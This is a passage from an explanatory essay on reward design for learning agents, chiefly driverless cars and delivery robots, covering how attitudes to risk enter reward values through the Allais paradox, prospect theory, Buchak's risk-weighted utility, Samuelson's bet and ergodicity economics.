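Skalse and Abate object that attaching utilities to endpoints requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward function may produce different behaviour in other environments. The objection is fairly weak for a crash, because a car can detect a collision or an arrival in any town without a map of every route. It is stronger for a delivery robot whose earnings depend on hundreds of small jobs, because the designer would have to match each endpoint to its total and redo this whenever the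 routes changed.

### Return as a quantity and return as utility

Utilities are supposed to include a person's attitude to risk already, so applying a square root to the return can count risk aversion twice. Whether it does depends on where the reward values came from.

If the designer obtained the values from standard gambles, the objection is correct. With a best outcome of 11 and a worst of 0, a value of 5 for the middle outcome means that the stakeholder finds it exactly as good as a 5 in 11 chance, or about 45%, of the best outcome. They must then prefer a 50% chance of the best outcome to the middle one. If they actually prefer the middle outcome, their indifference point is above 50%, and the middle outcome's value should be more than 5.5. In that case the designer measured the value wrongly and can correct it without introducing a square root.

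If the numbers measure a quantity such as money, distance or time, a 5 doesn't show the stakeholder's attitude to risk. Skalse and Abate have this case in mind when they compare a certain $900,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble averages $1,000,000, but most people would take the certain amount, partly because $2,000,000 is less than twice as useful to them. Averaging how much each outcome benefits them, rather than how much money it brings, accounts for this caution without counting it twice.

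A designer who confuses the two can make a car too cautious. With values of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −99,990 for a crash, the car drives only when the risk of a crash is below 1 in 10,000, as the passenger asked. If another engineer mistakes these values for ordinary points and doubles all losses to make the car risk-averse, a crash is worth −199,980 and the threshold falls to about 1 in 20,000. The car would then stay parked at a risk of 1 in 15,000, which the passenger would have accepted.

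Many reward functions mix measured quantities with utilities. A reward of −1 per minute usually starts as a measurement of time, while a crash penalty from a standard gamble is a utility. Adding them treats the minutes as utilities too, which is right only for a passenger who is indifferent between a certain 30-minute drive and an even chance of 10 or 50 minutes. A reward in dollars can have the same problem. Fuel and repair costs are amounts of money, but the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about small risks of death, so it already includes part of their attitude to risk.

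## What if no set of values fits the stakeholder's choices?

A designer who measures values with standard gambles, or adds information to the state, assumes that the stakeholder's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Some people answer questions about risk in ways that no utility function fits. The reward function then misranks at least one pair of the lotteries in those questions, whatever values the designer chooses.

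### The Allais choices as drives

Allais published the best-known example in 1953, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. In a version about drives, a passenger's first choice is between arriving late for certain and taking a faster route with an 89% chance of arriving late, a 10% chance of arriving on time and a 1% chance of crashing. A cautious passenger may well prefer the certain late arrival.

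In the second choice, the brakes have failed on a mountain road. One way down has an 11% chance of arriving late and an 89% chance of crashing. The other has a 10% chance of arriving on time and a 90% chance of crashing. The chances of survival now look almost the same, so the passenger may pick the road that could get them there on time.

Each choice seems reasonable, but no values fit both. Let T, L and C be the values of arriving on time, arriving late and crashing. The first choice requires

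L > 0.89L + 0.10T + 0.01C, or 0.11L > 0.10T + 0.01C.

The second requires

0.10T + 0.90C > 0.11L + 0.89C, or 0.10T + 0.01C > 0.11L.

These contradict each other whatever T, L and C are, so a larger crash penalty does not help. The passenger has violated the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share with a chance of 89%. That outcome is lateness in the first choice and a crash in the second.

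A designer can still match one of the passenger's two choices. If T is 10 and C is −50, the options tie in both choices when L is about 4.5. The agent picks the late arrival in both choices if L is higher, and the chance of being on time if L is lower. Since a car in working order never faces an 89% chance of crashing, the designer can fit the first choice and accept that the agent will misrank the options in the second. This compromise is less attractive if the passenger also changes their mind when the shared outcome is an ordinary one, such as a cancelled trip.

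A passenger who thinks a crash is vastly worse than being late has no reason to switch. If arriving on time scores 10 and a crash scores −199,990, an extra 1% chance of crashing lowers the expected return by about 2,000 points on either road, far more than arriving on time can add.

### How often people choose this way

People show the Allais pattern when they take the certain prize in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. Their accepted manuscript includes two more experiments and gives the design and results of all the experiments, which cover 9,152 pairs of choices.

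Conlisk (1989) offered students imaginary prizes of $1 million and $5 million with Allais's probabilities. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) used imaginary prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. Huck and Müller (2012) tested large and small prizes on a representative sample of the Dutch public and on students. Baillon and others (2016) used small real prizes. Their risky option had a 20% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing, compared with 10% and 1% in Allais's version. The last column of the table shows how many people switched in the opposite direction, which also violates independence.

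| Experiment | Prizes | People | Allais pattern | Opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | moderate, imaginary | 75 | 58.7% | 0% |
| Conlisk | millions, imaginary | 236 | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, lotteries in three steps | millions, imaginary | 212 | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | small, real | 49 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, public | millions, imaginary | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
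| Huck and Müller, public | small, real | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Huck and Müller, students | small, real | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon | small, real | 155 | 3.2% | 56.2% |

(The figures for Kahneman and Tversky are approximate, because Blavatskyy and colleagues had to reconstruct them from published percentages.)

The Allais pattern was about three times as common as its opposite across all the experiments with imaginary prizes, but slightly less common than its opposite in those with real prizes. It was also more common when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when the experimenter described each option as a single list of probabilities. Describing the options in stages or as frequencies made it rarer.

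Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found that people's choices in another of Allais's problems depend on the experiment's design in a similar way. In that problem, some people who preferred a certain smaller prize switch to the larger one when the experimenter divides the chances of winning in both options by the same number. The study's data include 14,909 observations from 143 designs.

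A designer's questions about crashes have several of the features that bring out the Allais pattern. The stakes are high and imaginary, arriving late is nearly as good as arriving on time when the alternative is a crash, and the chance of the worst outcome is tiny. The designer will therefore probably get some contradictory answers, but may get fewer by phrasing chances as "1 drive in 100" or by splitting a question into stages. However, the experiments were about winning money, not crashes.

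### A passenger who accepts no risk at all

Some people say that no saving of time would justify any added chance of a crash. This preference violates continuity, because no crash probability makes the fast route exactly as good as certain lateness. A passenger with this preference prefers lateness at every crash probability above zero, even 1 in a billion, but prefers the fast route at zero.

A finite penalty can only approximate this. Suppose arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late 9 and a crash −99,990. The agent takes the fast route when that route adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing. To make the agent refuse a risk of 1 in a billion, the designer has to lower the crash's value to about −1 billion, and the agent will still accept a risk of 1 in 10 billion.

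The approximation can be good enough. If routes that differ in crash risk always differ by at least 1 in a million, valuing a crash at −1 million makes the agent choose as the passenger wants every time. Smaller differences may not matter, since a car probably can't estimate its crash risk that precisely. However, penalties this large make training harder.

An infinite penalty would not solve the problem. Any drive with a chance of a crash would have an expected return of minus infinity, so a drive with a 1 in a billion chance would tie with one that crashes half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions lexicographic utility as an alternative, in which each option has a list of values that the agent compares in order. The car would compare crash probabilities first, and travel times only if the probabilities were exactly equal.

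This matches what the passenger said, but probably not what they want. Two routes almost never have exactly the same crash risk, so travel time would hardly ever matter, and the car would take a ten-hour detour to avoid a risk of 1 in a trillion. It would also never leave the driveway, because no drive is completely safe. A passenger who rides in cars has already accepted some risk to save time, so the designer can usually treat "no risk" as a very low crash threshold and ask more questions to find that threshold. If a regulator means "no risk" as a rule, a constraint may express it better than a penalty.

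*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) proposes a way to rank choices that involve rare disasters, such as global environmental ones. It argues that rankings based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are insensitive to low-probability events, and replaces those axioms with ones that require sensitivity to both low and high probabilities. The resulting rankings combine expected utility with a second criterion, based on the desire to avoid unlikely catastrophes. A designer would still have to decide how much weight to give the second criterion, which is as hard as choosing a penalty.

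### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, and revised it in 1992. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is often their present situation. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. People also weight outcomes by distorted probabilities. *Rediscovering Risk* describes how people typically give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, with the change often coming between 0.3 and 0.4.

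The 1992 version has the following formulas, which Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, later applied to drivers. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λx^β. The weight of a gain with probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the weight of a loss has the same form with δ in place of γ. (Lotteries with several gains or several losses need one more step, in which each outcome gets a difference between two such weights.)

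Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. They can be applied to the drive with a 90% chance of arriving, worth 10, and a 10% chance of a crash, worth −50. Staying parked, at 0, is the reference point. The gain then has a value of 7.6 and a weight of 0.71, and the loss a value of −70.3 and a weight of 0.17:

0.71 × 7.6 − 0.17 × 70.3 ≈ −6.6.

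The expected return of the drive was +4, so the agent sets out, but a person with these parameters stays at home. Loss aversion alone would reverse the choice, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2.25 × 50 = −2.25. The distorted probabilities alone would also reverse it, giving −1.4 with the original values. The curvature of the value function alone has little effect, lowering the value of the drive only to +3.7.

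Probability weighting also helps explain the Allais choices. With the 1992 estimates, raising the chance of a crash from 0 to 1% adds 0.040 to its weight, but going from 89% to 90% adds only 0.013. The same extra risk therefore counts about three times as much on the safe road as on the mountain road.

These results depend on parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles for money. Nobody has shown that those parameters apply to crashes, and the −50 is a number that a designer made up, not a sum of money. The theory also does not correct a badly chosen penalty. The crash threshold under these formulas is about 3.5%, which is stricter than the agent's 1 in 6 but still 700 times the 1 in 20,000 that the passenger wanted.

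The choice of reference point matters even more. Suppose the passenger takes arriving at work for granted. Staying at home is then a loss of 10, and a crash is a loss of 60. With the same parameters, staying home has a value of −17.1 and driving −14.1, so the passenger chooses to drive. Only the reference point has changed, while the outcomes and probabilities are the same. A designer who wanted to copy these preferences would first have to decide which reference point to use.

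### Predicting what cautious people will do

Prospect theory can help a robot predict what people nearby will do. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 Americans, recruited online, to imagine driving a rental car back to the agency and approaching a yellow light. A driver who stopped would return the car late and pay a fine, while one who accelerated might run a red light and get a $500 ticket. Accelerating was better on average when the light had a 5% chance of turning red, and stopping was better when the chance was 95%.

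Most people stopped in both cases, whether the researchers stated the 5% figure, reported that 19 of the last 380 cars had met a red light, or gave no figure. Most also stopped whether or not they had only eight seconds to decide. In other questions, where one option was much better on average, participants chose it 93% of the time. Their caution seems to have affected their choices mainly when the averages were close.

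Robots often use a model in which people usually choose the option with the higher expected reward but sometimes make random errors. Even if people are assumed to be very erratic, this model can predict at most an even split, never a majority for the option with the lower average. A model based on prospect theory can predict such a majority, and it matched the participants' choices significantly better at 5%, with no significant difference at 95%. However, it has more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce.

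People showed the same caution when they stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower, and the ten people in a laboratory study chose it in 75% of trials. When the robot used prospect theory to predict their choices, the laboratory participants finished sooner and the robot had to move less to stay out of their way.

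The participants gave up only one point on average by choosing the stable tower, so the study shows little about how much people would sacrifice for safety. Both tasks also involved single decisions with known rewards and probabilities. And the robot was predicting what its partners would do, not choosing for them. For example, a driverless car should predict that another driver may brake too early, but it doesn't need to copy that mistake.

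### Why curved utility cannot explain caution over small stakes

Economists traditionally explain caution about money with a curved utility function, such as the square root. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that this explanation has absurd consequences when applied to small stakes.

Suppose a person, however rich or poor, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. The $110 must then be worth less to them than the $100, so the dollars won are worth on average less than 10/11 as much as the dollars lost. If a curved utility function is the reason, the value of an extra dollar must fall to less than 10/11 of what it was each time the person becomes $210 richer, which is the difference between losing and winning. If they became $2,100 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less to them than 39 cents is now.

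Because each extra dollar is worth less as the person gains money, even an unlimited gain is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), or 2,310, times as much as an extra dollar today. Each dollar is worth more as the person loses money, so losing $1,680 takes away at least 2,400 times the value of that extra dollar. The person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

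The same arithmetic applies to time. Suppose a passenger refuses an even chance of saving 11 minutes or losing 10, and the designer fits this with an exponential utility function, which implies the same refusal however long the passenger has already been delayed. The car will then refuse an even chance of losing 168 minutes or saving any amount of time. To avoid this, the designer could count small delays in proportion to their length and treat only severe outcomes, such as a missed flight, as disproportionately bad.

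The theorem assumes that the person would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, or at least over a wide range, and that utility depends on total wealth. Loss aversion can explain the refusal without curvature, since a $100 loss weighted 2.25 times as heavily as a gain outweighs a $110 gain. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to rivals of expected utility, so the theorem is not simply a reason to abandon it. The theorem also has no bearing on a severe crash penalty, because that penalty concerns a large loss.

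### Errors that the designer should correct

A car could in principle rank lotteries exactly as its passenger does, even where the passenger's rankings contradict each other. Whether it should depends on whether we read the axioms as describing how people choose or how rational people would choose, a distinction Ahmed draws in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*. He notes that transitivity is probably false as a description of how people choose but much better supported as a requirement of rationality. The Allais experiments likewise show that many people violate independence, but not whether they are right to do so.

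One argument against such choices is a money pump. On the mountain road, suppose the car must first get round a bend, where it has an 89% chance of crashing. If it gets round, the passenger can choose to arrive late for certain, or take a gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of arriving on time and a 1 in 11 chance of crashing. Overall, planning to arrive late gives the passenger an 11% chance of arriving late, and planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of arriving on time, as in the second Allais choice.

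Before the bend, the passenger prefers the gamble and will pay a little to switch to it from the plan of arriving late. Once the car is past the bend, the original plan again guarantees a late arrival, so a passenger who gives extra weight to certainty will pay to switch back. The passenger has then paid twice to return to the original plan.

The passenger can avoid this by foreseeing the second change and refusing to pay for the first, or by sticking to the gamble after the bend. If they stick to it, they take a 1 in 11 chance of crashing when a safe arrival is available, only because of a danger that has passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that anyone who departs from expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or judge options by something other than their consequences. Critics of expected utility reply that the argument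 does not apply to their own theories, or that such behaviour is acceptable.

Savage made a different argument. When Allais first put the problem to him, Savage chose as most people do. He then rewrote it as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, changed his second choice, and said that he had corrected an error. For the drives, the tickets look like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
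|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain lateness | late | late | late |
| First choice, fast route | crash | on time | late |
| Second choice, 11% chance of lateness | late | late | crash |
| Second choice, 10% chance of being on time | crash | on time | crash |

The two choices are identical on tickets 1 to 11, and within each choice both options give the same result on tickets 12 to 100. The Big Questions' *How Rational Are You?* (2010) makes the same point with 89 red balls that pay the same whichever option a person picks. A person can decide between the options without knowing how much the red balls pay. Allais's questions differ only in that amount, and it is hard to see why it should change the answer.

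Allais's defenders reply that reading the table column by column hides what the passenger cares about. The first row is the only one with the same result on every ticket, and seeing this requires looking at the whole row.

### Buchak's defence of risk aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this reply into a theory. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational decision depends on utilities, probabilities and also the person's attitude to risk. Her formula, called risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it:

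REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, u₂ that of the next worst, and so on, and p₂ is the probability of getting the second outcome or a better one. The risk function r converts the probability of an improvement into its weight. It never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 90% chance gets a weight of only 0.81, so bad outcomes count for more.

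With r(p) = p², the drive with a 10% chance of crashing has a value of −50 + 0.81 × 60, or −1.4, so the passenger stays parked. The highest crash risk the passenger will accept falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 11.5, although the three outcomes keep their values of 10, 0 and −50. Prospect theory produces a similar result partly through loss aversion, which depends on a reference point, but Buchak's formula doesn't use one.

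The formula can also produce the Allais choices. Buchak uses utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for no money, $1 million and $5 million, and the same utilities can be given to a crash, a late arrival and a punctual one. Certain lateness then has a value of 1, and the fast route has a value of 0.9901. On the mountain road, the chance of being late has a value of 0.0121, and the chance of being on time has a value of 0.02. The passenger therefore takes the certain option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as Allais expected.

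These utilities put lateness halfway between a crash and a punctual arrival, which is more plausible for sums of money than for drives. With the same risk function, the Allais pattern appears only if lateness lies between about 33% and 83% of the way from a crash to a punctual arrival. Most passengers would place it above 99%, and the formula then favours lateness in both choices. So a passenger who makes both Allais choices about drives may not be following Buchak's theory either.

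Buchak argues that a person pursuing their goals has to decide how much to care about the worst cases compared with the better ones, and that utilities and probabilities don't settle this. Weighting every case by its probability is one of the permissible answers. She also proves that preferences satisfying axioms strictly weaker than those of expected utility determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point. Her theory therefore still rules out many sets of preferences.

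If Buchak is right, a standard gamble measures both the value a person gives an outcome and their attitude to risk. A passenger who is indifferent at a crash risk of 1 in 20,000 appears to give a crash a value of −199,990. With r(p) = p², the same answer implies a value of only about −100,000, and the rest of the caution comes from the risk function. The designer would have to ask more questions to separate the two, and a reward function can represent only the value.

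### Replies to Buchak

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that Buchak's theory has trouble accounting for the example that motivates it. Her formula can give a different value depending on whether one treats "$1 million" as a single outcome or as the many lives that might follow from it, whereas expected utility stays the same provided the single outcome has the average utility of those lives. With r(p) = p², three equally likely outcomes of 0, 1 and 2 have a value of 5/9. If someone merges the lower two and gives them their own risk-weighted value of 1/4, the total falls to 4/9. Buchak accepts that the formula applies only to outcomes described in full.

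Described in full, the certain million is also a gamble, because its winner may still fall ill or lose the money. Thoma and Weisberg spread each outcome over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million is worth 1. The riskier option then has a higher value than the certain million, 0.900 against 0.887. It also has the higher value in the second choice, so the Allais pattern disappears. A standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly more cautious risk function restore the pattern, but Thoma and Weisberg consider so little uncertainty about life implausible. They also find r(p) = p² extreme, because someone with that risk function would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

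The same difficulty would arise with a driverless car. A late arrival might have no consequences for the passenger, or it might lose them their job, so the ranking would depend on whether the designer treated it as one outcome or several. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) gives two answers to the objection, but in *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) find technical and philosophical problems with both.

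Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Pettigrew adds that expected utility can capture the preferences Buchak describes. Buchak responds to both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2020). One way to make expected utility fit is to describe outcomes in more detail. Crashing after turning down a safe drive might be worse than crashing when a crash was likely anyway. The C in the first Allais inequality would then differ from the C in the second, so the two inequalities would no longer contradict each other.

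A designer could apply this by recording in the state which options the agent turned down. But each new set of options might need its own crash value, and the designer would learn little about one set from the passenger's answers about another. And if every change of mind counts as a new outcome, hardly any pattern of choices could count as a mistake.

Philosophers have not settled whether the Allais choices are mistakes, but a designer can ask the passenger whether both choices should stand. The passenger may withdraw one of them after seeing the table of tickets, as Savage did, and the designer can then fit values to the other. Choices that depend on whether the passenger thinks of staying home as normal or as a loss are poor ones to copy, because the designer would have to pick one description arbitrarily. If the passenger understands the contradiction and still wants both choices, the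 designer can fit values to the choice the car is more likely to face, or replace expected return with another objective.

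## Does repeating a lottery many times justify ranking by the average?

Expected return can also be defended without the axioms, by appealing to repetition. The passenger in Allais's problem chooses once, but a driving policy is used for thousands of trips, over which good and bad luck largely cancel out. The total return will be close to the average multiplied by the number of trips, so it seems sensible to choose the policy with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists long-run arguments like this one and theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's as the two justifications for maximising expected utility.

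### A thousand trips

In the earlier example, a drive has a 90% chance of arriving, worth 10, and a 10% chance of crashing, worth −50. A single trip averages 4 with a standard deviation of 18, so luck affects the result far more than the average does. Over 1,000 independent trips, the total averages 4,000 with a standard deviation of 18 × √1,000, or about 570. The total is negative only if the car crashes at least 167 times, which has a chance of less than 1 in a billion. Staying parked returns 0, so driving is almost certain to return more over the 1,000 trips.

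It is also almost certain to crash between 70 and 130 times. The total is positive only because the designer let five safe arrivals make up for one crash. If a crash is worth −199,990, as it was for the passenger with a threshold of 1 in 20,000, 100 crashes bring the total to about −20 million, which is just as predictable. Repetition makes the total more predictable, but it does not correct the value given to a crash.

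Because returns add up, comparing 1,000 drives with 1,000 days at home always gives the same answer as comparing one drive with one day at home. If the returns are already the stakeholder's utilities, repetition therefore doesn't strengthen the case for driving. It can matter when the return measures a quantity, such as minutes, and the stakeholder cares about the total. Suppose the motorway to the station takes 28 minutes on average, with a jam one day in five, and the back road always takes 30. Over 250 commutes, the motorway saves 500 minutes on average, and the chance that it loses time over the year is about 1 in 40. A passenger who dislikes the gamble on any one morning may reasonably accept it for the year. But if they have a train to catch 35 minutes after leaving home each day, they will miss about 50 trains, which may matter more to them than the minutes saved.

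### Who receives the average?

Suppose a car crashes once in 40,000 trips. A passenger who makes two trips a day for 40 years has about an even chance of never crashing, and otherwise will probably crash once or twice. A company whose cars make 100,000 trips a day will average two or three crashes a day. The company can plan around that average, but the passenger can't use an average to predict whether they will crash.

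Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk for a self-driving car depends on whom it acts for. If it acts for its user, it should make each choice as the user would on reflection, and people are often cautious in ways that seem neither irrational nor immoral. If it acts for a designer or regulator, each choice is one of many similar choices. Thoma argues that risk neutrality is then the only reasonable policy, because it almost certainly leads to better results overall.

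Under Buchak's formula for risk-weighted expected utility, with the risk function r(p) = p², a single drive is worth −1.4, so a cautious passenger stays at home. If a regulator with the same values and risk function applies the formula to the total of 1,000 independent drives, they are worth about 3,680, not far below the plain average of 4,000, so the regulator sends the cars out. This doesn't settle whether the car should take the passenger's view or the regulator's, and Thoma thinks designers have adopted risk neutrality without much scrutiny.

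### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a coin toss on which they would win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. He would come out ahead with 34 or more wins, so his chance of losing money overall would be less than 1 in 2,000.

Samuelson replied that the colleague was being inconsistent. The most he could lose had risen from $100 to $10,000, and an expected-utility maximiser has to weigh that loss, however unlikely. Samuelson then proved that if someone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the bets might lead to, they must also refuse any finite sequence of them. The proof works backwards from the last toss. Before that toss, the person would rather stop, whatever has happened so far, so 100 bets are worse than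 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The proof is sound, but it makes the demanding assumption that the person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned that a long sequence might be acceptable if the person would take single bets once they were richer, provided that losses were not too painful. Rabin's arithmetic makes the assumption look even stranger, because it implies that someone whose curved utility function led them to refuse this bet at every level of wealth would, after winning $3,000, value another dollar at less than a thousandth of what it was worth before. An expected-utility maximiser with ordinary savings should probably accept the single bet.

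The colleague may not have been maximising expected utility. Someone who counts losses a little more than three times as heavily as gains, and judges a set of bets by its total gain or loss, would refuse one or two bets but accept 100. Samuelson reports that his colleague did refuse two.

Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. An insurer that covers more ships faces more possible losses, and each of its owners becomes safer only when more owners share those losses. A car company's owners can share its repair bills in this way, but they can't share a passenger's broken spine.

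### Gains that multiply

In the examples so far, each result adds to the total. The average can mislead more seriously when each result multiplies the total. The physicist Ole Peters popularised one such gamble. A player starts with $100 and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50%, and tails lowers it by 40%.

The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. After two rounds, a player who started with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36 with equal probability. The mean is $110.25, though three of the four results are losses.

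| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 100 | about $13,000 | about $0.52 | about 14% |
| 1,000 | about 10²³ dollars | almost nothing | about 1 in 7,000 |

The mean grows because a shrinking share of players wins ever larger sums. More rounds make the average less representative of what a player gets, the opposite of what happened with the 1,000 trips.

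A player who can choose how much to bet typically does better by staking only part of their wealth. If they stake a fraction F each round, their mean wealth grows by 5% × F per round, so maximising expected wealth means staking everything. Their typical wealth changes by a factor of √((1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F)) per round. It grows fastest at F = 0.25, by about 0.6% a round, and shrinks when F is above 0.5. Gamblers call choosing F to maximise typical growth the Kelly criterion.

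### Ergodicity economics

Physicists call a quantity ergodic when its average across many parallel copies of a process equals its average over time in a single copy. Wealth gains in the coin game are not ergodic. Peters and Adamou (2018) argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* that a decision-maker lives through only one copy, so the average across copies may be irrelevant to them. Peters and Adamou propose that people instead maximise the long-run growth of their wealth, and call this approach ergodicity economics.

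The two theories often lead to the same choices. Peters and Adamou prove that maximising long-run growth is equivalent to maximising expected utility if the utility function matches the way wealth changes. That function is a straight line when gains add and the logarithm when they multiply. A designer who wants an agent to play the coin game well can therefore keep expected return as the objective and reward each increase in the logarithm of wealth. Choosing the logarithm is a particular form of risk aversion about the return.

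Many economists object to the larger claims. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility theory ranks single choices and doesn't assume that they are repeated or that anyone receives the average. They also give an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. Someone starts with $10,000 and plays three rounds. Under one process, each round always divides their wealth by 1,000, leaving less than a cent after the third. Under the other, each round has a 99.99% chance of multiplying their wealth by 10, but otherwise destroys practically all of it. Nearly everyone would choose the second, which has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. The first has the higher average growth rate because the second's rare loss is so extreme. That loss would almost certainly occur over a very long sequence, but it is very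 unlikely in three rounds.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. In the standard problem of dividing savings between shares and a safe asset, everyone should choose the same division under ergodicity economics, whereas expected utility theory allows for differences in caution. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, maximising growth means borrowing to put 125% of one's wealth in shares. An investor with twice the risk aversion of logarithmic utility would put in 62.5%. Toda also doubts that the approach can handle ordinary problems in which people earn, spend and save at different ages.

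Peters and Adamou make a testable prediction, that people's apparent utility functions change when gains switch from adding to multiplying, and they cite experiments that support it. Doctor and colleagues dispute an early version of one of these experiments, by Meder and others, in which people made 312 choices with each kind of gain. Participants were more cautious when gains multiplied, but Doctor and colleagues note that multiplied gains are also harder to work out, which could itself make people cautious.

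A reward designer doesn't need to take sides in this dispute. Both sides accept the mathematics of the coin game, and under either theory a stakeholder who wants typical wealth to grow should get a logarithmic reward. But a logarithmic reward doesn't suit the three-round example, and it doesn't suit a crash either, because being injured is not like losing a fixed percentage of one's arrivals.

### Learning to play the coin game

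Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to choose the stake in the coin game. They ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting with wealth of 100, and the median final wealth was 0.00025. When they rewarded increases in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median was 5,645. Staking a quarter of current wealth every round would give a median of about 50,000, so neither policy was close to the best for a typical player.

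The first agent had still done what it was trained to do. Its mean over a million further runs was about 48,000, while the agent trained on logarithms had a mean of about 16,000 over its 100 runs. Maximising expected return and maximising the typical result lead to different policies here, and better training would not change that.

The logarithm was easy to choose because the researchers knew the rules of the game. For other tasks, they estimate a suitable transformation from the returns themselves, by measuring how the size of each change depends on the total so far. In the coin game, the estimated transformation raised the median to 17,517. They also tried it on two simple control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It helped slightly with balancing a pole, and it succeeded at moving a robot arm to a target, where the standard method failed. Each comparison used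 only five runs.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews two further methods. One maximises a weighted mix of expected return and estimated long-run growth. The other makes the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, so that it experiences how gains compound. All three methods improve on standard training in the coin game, but researchers have so far tried them only in fairly simple environments.

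### Ruin that ends the sequence

The 2026 review also describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on average once in 100 trips. A safe route around the crowd takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, yet a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed.

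The problem here comes from averaging over single trips, and expected return can correct it if each trajectory covers the robot's whole working life. After n trips, the direct route has earned 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) points on average, because a destroyed robot earns nothing more, while the safe route has earned 80n. The safe route is ahead from 23 trips onwards. The designer therefore needs to let the sequence continue after each delivery and avoid heavy discounting, because the agent chooses the direct route again if the discount factor is below about 0.92 per trip. In the coin game, a longer horizon doesn't help, because staking everything maximises expected wealth over any number of rounds.

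A car's trips have the same structure as the robot's. If a designer scores each trip separately and scores a fatal crash as −50, that score leaves out the later trips the crash prevents the passenger from making.

### Cars that fail together

The calculation for 1,000 trips assumed that a crash in one car doesn't make a crash in another more likely. Cars in a fleet usually share software, so an update that misreads a new kind of road marking can affect all of them on the same morning.

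In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that a shared fault makes all 1,000 cars crash and a 90% chance that they all arrive. The average total is still 4,000, but the actual total is either 10,000 or −50,000. Repetition has removed none of the uncertainty. Even a weak connection makes a large difference. If the correlation between any two trips is ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n trips is

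18 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

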